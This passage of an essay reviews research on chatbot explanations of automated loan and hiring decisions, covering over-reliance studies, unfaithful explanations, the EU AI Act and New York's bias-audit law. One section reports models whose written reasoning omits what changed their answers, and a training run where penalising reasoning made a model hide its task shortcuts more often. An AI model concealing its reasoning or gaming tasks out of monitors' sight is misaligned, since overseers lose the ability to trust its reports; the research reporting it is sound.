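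| Would I have got the loan without the bill? | The model, on her data without the bill | 620 points, approved |
| Whose bill is it? | Nothing suitable | The program can only show her the entry |

The answer to the last question would win her case, but no explanation method can provide it, because the model uses the entry without checking it.

An early system of this kind was TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. A language model translates the user's question into a command, such as "change" or "predict", in a small programming language. The system runs the command and inserts the result into a prewritten sentence. The best version translated 63.5% of test questions about German credit data into exactly the right command. When the translation is wrong, the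 user may get a correct answer to a different question.

Newer explainers use general-purpose language models to pick functions from a list. They differ in whether the language model also writes the answer. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tests a system in which the language model never receives the results, so it cannot misreport them. Other systems pass the results to the language model to describe, which makes the conversation smoother but gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

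### Easier than searching

Slack and colleagues had 45 health workers answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person used TalkToModel for half the questions and a dashboard, a screen of charts and menus, for the other half. With TalkToModel they were right on 91.8% of the questions they answered, compared with 66.1% with the dashboard. They also gave up less often with TalkToModel. If the questions they gave up on count as wrong, the scores are about 79% with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

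To answer the questions, participants had to look something up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the factors. The experiment is good evidence that chat spares people from working through menus. It did not test whether participants could tell a wrong prediction from a right one, which someone contesting a decision needs to do.

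Later comparisons are less one-sided. Barbu and colleagues gave five people with healthcare backgrounds a chat and a dashboard that used the same model and the same explanation methods. The participants found the chat easier to start with, but liked seeing general and individual information side by side on the dashboard. The researchers interviewed three of them, and all three wanted a combination of the two, though the study is too small to settle which works better. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), which introduced the same chat system for models of energy use in buildings, reports that the system can improve understanding among experts and practitioners.

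### Giving up a correct judgment

Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) measured it in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, with 306 people who played loan officers. Each participant read ten loan applications and decided whether each applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI system's advice and could change their decision. The researchers chose the applications so that the advice was right for seven of the ten.

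All five groups got the advice, and four also got explanations of it. One of these four had a dashboard with five explanation methods. Two had a scripted chat in which they clicked on prepared questions, and for one of those two groups the chat also referred to the factors each participant had named as most important. The fourth could type anything to an agent that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

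The main measure of over-reliance is how often participants kept their initial decision when it was correct and the advice was wrong. A second measure is how often they switched to the advice when it was correct and their initial decision was wrong.

| Group | Kept own correct decision | Switched to correct advice | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 minutes |
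| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat with the user's own factors | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four groups that received explanations kept their correct decisions significantly less often than the group that received none. The language-model group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group. The scripted-chat groups did not differ significantly from either of those two. More than half of the total drop, from 0.57 to 0.29, appeared in the dashboard group, which had no chat, so chat cannot be the only cause.

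The explanations may also have helped people accept good advice, but only the first scripted chat did better than no explanations on this measure. The overall test (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). Every group averaged below 70%, so participants would have scored higher by always following the advice. Over-reliance did little harm here because most of the advice was right. It would do far more harm in a review of contested refusals, where the purpose is to find the wrong ones. The measure is also rather coarse, since each participant's score for keeping correct decisions is based on at most three cases.

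Participants with a scripted chat did not rate their understanding of the AI system significantly higher than those with the dashboard did, and He and colleagues report no support for their hypothesis. They did not find significantly greater trust with the chat either. In the study's abstract, however, they claim that chat led to a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did.

The language-model group did significantly worse than all the other groups with explanations on an objective measure of how well people understood the factors. The researchers compared the three factors each participant named as most important with the model's ranking, as estimated by SHAP. This test is imperfect because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly. But the language-model group agreed with the AI's advice in 89% of their final decisions, so disagreement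 is unlikely to explain their low scores. They seem to have accepted the AI's conclusions while giving different reasons for them.

The comparison with the language-model agent is less reliable than the others because the researchers added that group as a follow-up, after registering their plans. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a current one would probably choose and describe explanations better, though it might also be more persuasive.

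He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. In their data, participants who reported more understanding and trust tended to keep fewer of their correct decisions. However, people generally inclined to trust automated systems also reported more understanding and relied on the advice more, so this correlation does not show that an illusion was the cause. A better test would be to ask people to predict the model's result for new applicants and say how confident they are. There would be an illusion if chat raised their confidence but not their score.

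The participants' role was most like that of the human reviewers Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires. A reviewer who rightly doubts a refusal may drop that doubt after asking a chatbot why the model made it. Having reviewers write down their own view first may not prevent this, since He's participants did so and still gave up most of their correct decisions once they had explanations.

### Who checks the answers

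People also differ in how critically they use a chatbot. For *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built one that explains a predicted risk of heart disease and suggests ways to lower it. Of the 34 participants, who played patients, 14 had little or no experience with chatbots and 20 had used them before.

Most participants completed the tasks. For example, 94% found out how a sample patient could reduce the risk. The experienced users scored about 19% higher than the novices and asked more follow-up questions. About 65% of the experienced users checked the chatbot's suggestions against the charts, compared with 29% of the novices. Yet both groups trusted the chatbot about equally. One participant trusted it because "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it".

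Bhattacharya and colleagues think this may be a sign of over-reliance, but they did not measure over-reliance directly. Their study also had no group without the chatbot, so it cannot show whether talking to the chatbot helped or harmed anyone. It suggests that a right to ask questions may most benefit people who already know what to ask a chatbot.

The chatbot suggested changes only to factors that patients can modify, such as weight. This is sensible for medical advice, but a lender that did the same might leave out payment history, and the woman who was refused credit would never learn about the stranger's bill.

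### Chat compared with a written guide

Many people find dashboards hard to use, so a dashboard is a fairly weak comparison for chat. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared chat with a stronger alternative, a written list of questions and answers, in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* Their 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All participants saw charts of how the model worked. Some could ask a language model about the charts, and the others could consult the written list.

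The researchers then took away both kinds of help and tested what people had learned. The chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and the guide group 47%. On questions about where the model went wrong, they scored 34% and 31%. Neither difference was significant, nor was the difference in the accuracy of their predictions.

These results are preliminary, and a study of this size could reliably detect only a large difference. The participants also made only modest use of the help. Even so, this comparison matters most for choosing between documents and dialogue, and a good document did about as well as dialogue. The researchers based the guide partly on questions that people asked in a pretest. A lender could likewise base a guide on the questions that refused applicants ask most often.

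### Learning what an explanation leaves out

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for chat. The researchers first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about explanations of a credit-limit decision. The participants mostly read the explanations correctly but drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. Seven of the nine assumed that the factors in a counterfactual had mattered most in the original decision.

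Similarly, the woman who was refused might take the true statement about €900 more income to mean that income was her main problem, even though she lost three times as many points because of the bill.

An ordinary conversational explainer often failed to correct such misreadings because it gave people the right explanation for their question without telling them why their earlier conclusion was wrong. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells people what the current explanation cannot show, then gives them one that answers their question.

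The experiment had 316 participants. One group got only an explanation and a short note about it. A second group also had a chat that stated the explanation's limits, and a third had the full version of the chat, which added the missing explanation. Participants with a chat had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. Participants could answer only four from the explanation they saw, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

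| Explanation shown | Questions | No chat | Chat that states limits | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | All ten | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature attribution | The six it could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves showing the effect of changing one factor | All ten | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curves showing the effect of changing one factor | The six they could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

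(The attribution scores do not quite add up. The separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions imply 44% and 72% overall, not 49.3% and 76.0%, but the gain is about 27 points either way.)

People without the chat scored below the 60% they would have got by answering "cannot tell" every time. Users of the full version scored above 60%. They also did better than the first group on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to tick "cannot tell".

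This benefit is substantial, and it lasted at least a few minutes after the chat was gone. It is less certain that the conversation produced it, because the chat groups also received more information and spent about six minutes longer on the study. A written page with the same warnings and the missing explanation might have worked as well, but Xuan and colleagues did not test one. They also measured how well people understood the explanations, but not whether people could find a mistake in a decision.

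### Whether people think the process is fair

Other experiments measure how people feel about a decision process. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a loan-approval scenario and varied whether it included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's view of how fairly the lender had informed them, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

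*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests, based on this result, that having a human involved may not by itself make a process seem fairer. If so, Uber would gain little goodwill by mentioning its risk team in Kraków, and more by letting drivers reply to the team. But the participants in the experiment had no real refusal to contest. MacCoun's warning also applies here, because people may value a chance to object even if it never changes anything.

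In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) later studied what people would need to contest a decision, using the detection of illegal holiday rentals as their case. People wanted somebody to help them understand the decision and support them in challenging it, and they wanted to know who was responsible.

That person need not work for the organisation making the decision. *humans in the contestability loop designing for social counselors* (2026) describes an interface, designed with social counsellors, for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. A counsellor is on the client's side and may have seen the same mistake in other cases. A lender's chatbot could also draw on other cases, but it would not be on the client's side.

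### Why refused applicants may react differently

Most participants in these experiments gave advice, made decisions or answered questions about strangers. In He's study, participants earned an extra five pence for each correct loan decision. Even studies about people affected by decisions tend to use imaginary cases. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants read about Jane, who asks her bank's chatbot why she was refused a loan.

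A person refused a loan has a reason to doubt the system and knows things about herself that the model doesn't, so she may resist a wrong explanation that a paid participant would accept. The figure of 0.11 therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would persuade nine in ten wrongly refused applicants to give up a good case. She may also reject a correct explanation because she wants the money. Her knowledge of herself doesn't help much when the mistake lies in how the model weighs correct data.

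In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticized most studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves rather than examining them in relation to the right to contest. There still seems to be no published experiment that gave one group a letter and another a conversation about their own refusals, then counted how many wrong decisions each group got changed.

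A lender could run an experiment with applicants it has refused. All of them would receive a letter giving the specific reasons for their refusal, and a randomly chosen half would also be offered a chat about it. Independent reviewers would then check all the files, and the lender would correct any errors they found, so that nobody would permanently lose a loan because of the group they were assigned to.

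The experiment would need many applicants. Suppose that 5% of refusals are wrong, and that applicants get 10% of those corrected without the chat and 20% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the experiment would need about 200 wrongly refused people in each group, or about 8,000 refusals in total. A large lender has that many, but reviewing them all would be expensive.

A laboratory version would be cheaper. Participants could fill in a questionnaire about their own lives, and a model could decide from the answers who receives a £20 bonus. The researchers would warn everyone that records may contain mistakes, then alter one entry for some participants so that the model refuses them. Like real applicants, these people would have money at stake and know the truth about themselves. Some would get a letter and others a chat, and all could contest the refusal before a reviewer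 who did not know which records had been altered. The experiment should also include people whom the model refused correctly, because a chat that encouraged everybody to object would get more errors corrected but also send the reviewers many hopeless cases.

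## Convincing explanations that are not faithful

In the experiments with conversational explainers, people were often persuaded to follow wrong advice. An explanation can also misdescribe the decision itself, and reading it closely will not reveal this. There are three main causes. The explanation method may approximate the model badly. The organisation may choose the most flattering of several explanations that are all valid in some sense. Or a language model may produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

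### Approximations that miss

Some methods explain a complicated model by approximating it with a simple formula, and developers may judge the formula by how often it reproduces the model's results. A high score can be misleading. If a lender's model refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, a formula that matches the model 95% of the time differs from it in 500 cases, and all 500 could be refusals. Half of the refused applicants would then be given reasons based on a formula that would have approved them.

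A formula can also give the right result for the wrong reasons. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained two very different models on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for a case where they agreed.

They also trained a classifier on breast cancer data, reaching 96% accuracy, and then retrained it on random labels, which gave it nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both versions correctly, but finding the charts sensible would not have given a doctor a reason to trust either one.

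### Choosing the explanation that suits the lender

A bad approximation misleads by accident, but the main argument of Bordt and colleagues concerns organisations that have something to gain from a particular explanation. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model all want the best explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a customer, however, knows she may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has little incentive to give her real insight.

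According to Bordt and colleagues, a complex model generally has no single true reason for a result, so somebody has to choose the explanation method, its settings, and the people with whom it compares the applicant. When they applied four methods to the same model and the same person, SHAP and a method based on counterfactuals ranked different characteristics as the most important. With a common type of model and the data on German loan applicants, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. No objective standard determines which of these explanations is correct, so the bank can send the most convenient one without lying, and a judge will find it hard to fault the choice.

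Changing only the comparison group can change the main reason in an explanation. In this invented example, a 24-year-old man has 570 points and needs 600. The lender's model adds up points, so the Shapley value of each factor is his points for that factor minus the group's average. His points equal both groups' averages on every factor not in the table.

| Factor | His points | Average of applicants under 30 | Effect | Average of all applicants | Effect |
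|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 150 | −30 | 160 | −40 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 95 | −5 | 150 | −60 |

Suppose a lender rejects a young man's loan application. His income is too low compared with people his age, and his credit history is too short compared with all applicants. The lender could defend either comparison, the first because it compares like with like and the second because he was competing with applicants of all ages. But only the explanation about credit history might make him wonder whether the lender's model discriminates against young people, so a lender worried about that question would tell him about his income instead.

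Rerunning the model would not reveal the choice, because 30 more points on either factor would have got the applicant the loan. He also has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, unlike CK, who could see that Dun & Bradstreet's favourable picture of her contradicted the refusal.

Researchers have also shown repeatedly that organisations can deliberately manipulate explanation methods.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that when interests conflict, post-hoc explanations of individual decisions are either trivial or harmful. This seems too sweeping. A lender gains nothing by turning away a good customer because a stranger's phone bill is in her file, so it has little reason to conceal the bill from her. She also doesn't need to know the single true reason for her refusal, because the bill is in her file and led to the refusal whichever explanation method the lender prefers. The conflict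 is much greater when an honest answer would reveal discrimination or another unlawful practice.

Their argument does show that organisations should not choose the settings after seeing who has complained. A regulator could prescribe the comparison group or require lenders to register one in advance. The CFPB partly prescribes the comparison for American scorecards, although it accepts either of two averages.

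### When a language model gives its own reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), the process behind an answer is hard to observe directly, so researchers look for behaviour that the written reasons cannot explain.

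In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

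Both models are old now, and the rates depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but it used only hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. Other researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the reasoning probably did not produce it. These tests suggest that faithfulness also varies with the task, so nobody can apply a rate from exam questions to a lender's chatbot.

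*Lie to Me* also mentions evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. A refused applicant would normally see only the answer.

Another test is to ask a model whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, and then ask in a separate chat whether B is a greater risk than A. If it answers yes both times and gives plausible reasons each time, at least one set of reasons is a rationalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely so.

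Training can make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well on a task without really doing it) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

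Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), records that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts. The experiment was small, did not feed into any product and did not involve loans. Still, a model that a lender trained to stop mentioning postcodes might keep using them.

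The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Regulators therefore cannot assume that newer models' written reasons will be easier to trust.

These findings apply most directly when a language model makes the decision, for example by reading CVs and rejecting candidates. If a scorecard refuses a loan and a chatbot explains the refusal, the chatbot's reasoning did not cause the refusal. Whether its explanation is faithful then depends on whether it has access to what the scorecard did.

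### Looking up an answer or composing one

The woman with the stranger's phone bill might ask her lender's chatbot whether her address counted against her. The lender's model doesn't use how long people have lived at their address, so a chatbot that looks up the calculation will find no such input and answer no. If it relies instead on general knowledge of lending, it might reply that lenders value stability and she moved only recently. That answer is plausible because some lenders do consider time at an address, but it isn't why she was refused.

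The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which a guess about lenders in general cannot provide. American lenders must also give accurate reasons. A warning that the chatbot may make mistakes probably wouldn't satisfy either duty, because the applicant would still not know why the lender refused her.

Looking up the calculation is much safer, but the lender must have kept a record of it. If the lender refused her in March and retrained its model in June, a chatbot that runs the current model in July will describe the new model's calculation instead of the one that led to her refusal. The lender therefore needs to save her data, the model version and the result when it makes the decision.

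Even in a good record, a SHAP value depends on the comparison group the lender chose, so a chatbot that repeats the value accurately also repeats the effect of that choice. If a language model words the answer, it can still misreport the saved figures.

### Why sources help more than explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes people accept a chatbot's right and wrong answers. Each of 308 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an invented language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

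| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Participants who saw only an answer agreed more with the wrong ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, participants were correct 44.5% of the time with the answer only, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

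Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with.

The explanations in this experiment were arguments that an answer was true, not accounts of how Theta had reached it. A chatbot that composes reasons for refusing a loan gives much the same kind of argument, so the result is relevant to it. For a loan applicant, the equivalent of Theta's sources would be the entry in her file or the saved calculation. But Theta linked to outside websites that were generally accurate, while a lender keeps its own records. A link to the calculation would help her catch a mistake by the chatbot, but not a mistake in the calculation itself.

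### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Organisations and lawmakers could use several safeguards against false answers, but there is little direct evidence for most of them.

| Safeguard | What it could catch or prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tied to the decision record | Composed reasons | Indirect, from Kim's experiment with sources |
| Saved transcripts | False answers that come to light later | Apparently none |
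| Checking an explanation's predictions against the model | Bad approximations and composed reasons | Computer experiments |
| Liability for false answers | Careless use of chatbots | Individual court cases |
| Readable models | Bad approximations | Studies of accuracy, but not of conflicting interests |

Checking an explanation's predictions, by rerunning the model with the change it mentions, has the firmest basis. Bordt and colleagues took counterfactuals that worked for one model of the German loan data and tried them on another model that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half worked. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, an examiner who tried five from the wrong model would see all five succeed only about 3% of the time. Real counterfactuals overlap, so the examiner might need more than five.

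Bordt and colleagues object that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but refused applicants act on the explanations they receive, so somebody should also check whether those explanations are true.

With transcripts, such an examiner could compare each statement in a chat with the saved decision. But an applicant who never suspects anything would benefit only if a regulator checked a sample of transcripts without waiting for complaints.

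Courts have begun to hold companies liable for their chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong account of its bereavement fare rules. He could prove the mistake because the airline's website stated the real rule. Someone refused a loan has no such page, so liability would probably do little without saved records. Liability might also lead lenders to make their chatbots vague, since a vague answer is harder to prove false.

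Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on how they perform when interests conflict. The example of the 24-year-old is a reason for some caution, because his lender's model only adds up points, yet the lender could still choose which reason to give him as the main one. The lender could not do this if it had to give him the whole table.

### Do follow-up questions expose false reasons?

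Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues had watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. The researchers then had participants repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong.

Participants in Kim's study kept the same answer in 44 of 47 tasks and changed a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. The follow-up questions did not visibly reduce accuracy, but they raised confidence more often than they corrected answers. He and colleagues' loan experiment, in which people with a language-model agent kept the fewest of their own correct decisions, gives similar evidence. Kim's study was too small to be conclusive, and its participants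 had no money at stake.

Some people did catch contradictions. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. In the larger experiment, participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This comparison is less reliable than the others, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction and the researchers had not planted them.

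A convincing explanation can also discourage people from asking questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without support, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. This fell to 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

Language models often change their answers when users challenge them, so a chatbot's concession is weak evidence that the user is right. If the woman objects that her address can't have mattered and the chatbot agrees, she still doesn't know whether its first answer was wrong or whether it agreed only because she objected. It would be more useful to ask for something she can check against evidence outside the chat, such as which company reported the unpaid bill and on what date.

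A regulator, unlike her, could open 50 separate chats with the chatbot and ask the same question about one refusal in each. A chatbot that looks up the answer should give the same reason every time, while one that composes its answers may give several. Even if the reason is the same in all 50 chats, the regulator has to compare it with the saved decision, because a chatbot can repeat a false reason.

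## Files and audits: the AI Act's documentation and New York's hiring law

One good argument for static documentation is that a regulator can compare a chatbot's answer with the lender's decision only if the lender recorded it. An organisation that writes a file before anyone complains can't tailor it to the person complaining, and an examiner can still check it years later. Files on many people can also reveal discrimination that none of them would discover by asking about their own case.

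The EU's AI Act relies on documentation that mostly regulators will read. New York City instead requires employers to publish statistics on how their hiring software treats different groups.

### What a rejected applicant cannot find out by asking

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer whose software picks 300 men and 200 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.67. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages the group with the lower rate. This rule of thumb is known as the four-fifths rule.

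A rejected woman who asks why might learn that the software marked her down for a two-year gap in her career. This could be true, and many rejected men may have received the same answer. If the software had picked women at the men's rate, another 100 women would have got interviews, or one in eight of the 800 it rejected, but she can't tell whether she would have been one of them.

Rerunning her application with one fact changed could even mislead her. If the software doesn't use the applicant's sex, it will also reject a man with the same gap, and she may conclude that sex had nothing to do with it. But if more women than men have career gaps, the penalty for gaps could be keeping women out. The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup by changing her date of birth had an easier task because its software allegedly screened people by age directly.

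A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination. American law on "disparate impact" covers hiring practices that create unfair barriers for a group. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows adds that the Trump administration is attacking disparate impact protection. A low ratio can also occur by chance when the numbers are small. If 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women get interviews, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more interview for a woman would bring it to 1.

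### The AI Act's files

The AI Act requires four main kinds of record for high-risk systems. The duties do not start until December 2027 for systems that assess borrowers or job applicants.

| Record | What it covers | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | The system's purpose and logic, design choices, training data, and tests for accuracy and discriminatory effects | The maker and the authorities |
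| Logs (Article 12) | Events the system records automatically while it runs | The maker, the deciding organisation and the authorities |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The system's abilities, limits and accuracy, and how staff should interpret and oversee it | The deciding organisation |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The groups the system may affect, the risks to them, human oversight and arrangements for complaints | The deciding organisation and the market surveillance authority |

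Article 27 requires an impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants does not have to write one.

An examiner investigating the software in the example could use the technical documentation, which should contain the maker's test results for different groups and explain what the maker designed the software to optimise. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection and AI law, authorities can also obtain the data sets and, in certain cases, the source code. An organisation that fails to keep or supply the necessary information can face sanctions for that alone.

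The rejected woman has no right to read the technical file. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* mentions two reasons for such secrecy: competitors could copy a system, and people could learn to evade it, as a student might after learning how a university's cheating detector works. Under Article 86, the woman can ask about the system's role in her own case, but the answer need not include anyone else's results.

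She can consult a public register, where makers must list most high-risk systems. Each entry should briefly describe the system's inputs and logic and, outside policing and migration, include the instructions for use. Public authorities that use a system must add a summary of their impact assessment, but private banks do not have to. She would not learn from the register how many men and women the employer's software had rejected.

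Files also go out of date. In an example from *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a hospital changes the model behind a diagnosis tool but not the documents describing it. The authority might then order safeguards that make no sense for the new model. An examiner therefore has to confirm which version an organisation used before relying on its file.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has applied it since 5 July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it will use the tool. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk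 for employers* (2026).

DLA Piper also describes a right to opt out by requesting another selection process. But according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, an employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

Auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. They need not consider age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance employers need not act on the result, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the audited tool, although the disparity might still violate other anti-discrimination laws.

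### How employers could decide they were exempt

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would. They checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

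These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit may not have used such software. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

But the numbers are hard to interpret mainly because of how the law defines a covered tool. The law applies if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software. One bases 40% of its decision on the software's score and 30% each on the CV and a written test. The other weights all three equally. Only the first needs an audit, even though the software may treat a candidate identically at both and she cannot see the weights.

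Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether the absence of documents is lawful.

Employers also had a reason to prefer exemption, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue or attract a federal investigation. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. It also cites interviews in which several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that two of the 25 companies known to have posted audits had later removed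 them.

The lesson for the EU is to make it easy for outsiders to check whom the law covers. A duty to register every tool that ranks or rejects applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it, would at least show regulators who should have an audit.

### What the published audits left out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024, which came from 44 reports. Finding them took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

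In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study found only nine such ratios among 386, but the figures differ partly because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. The 386 ratios came from just 13 different reports, and if the nine low ones were scattered at random across those reports, about half of the reports would have at least one.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming everyone with missing data belonged to one group. If *s* of that group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants had missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

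Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio anywhere between 0.53 and 1.2.

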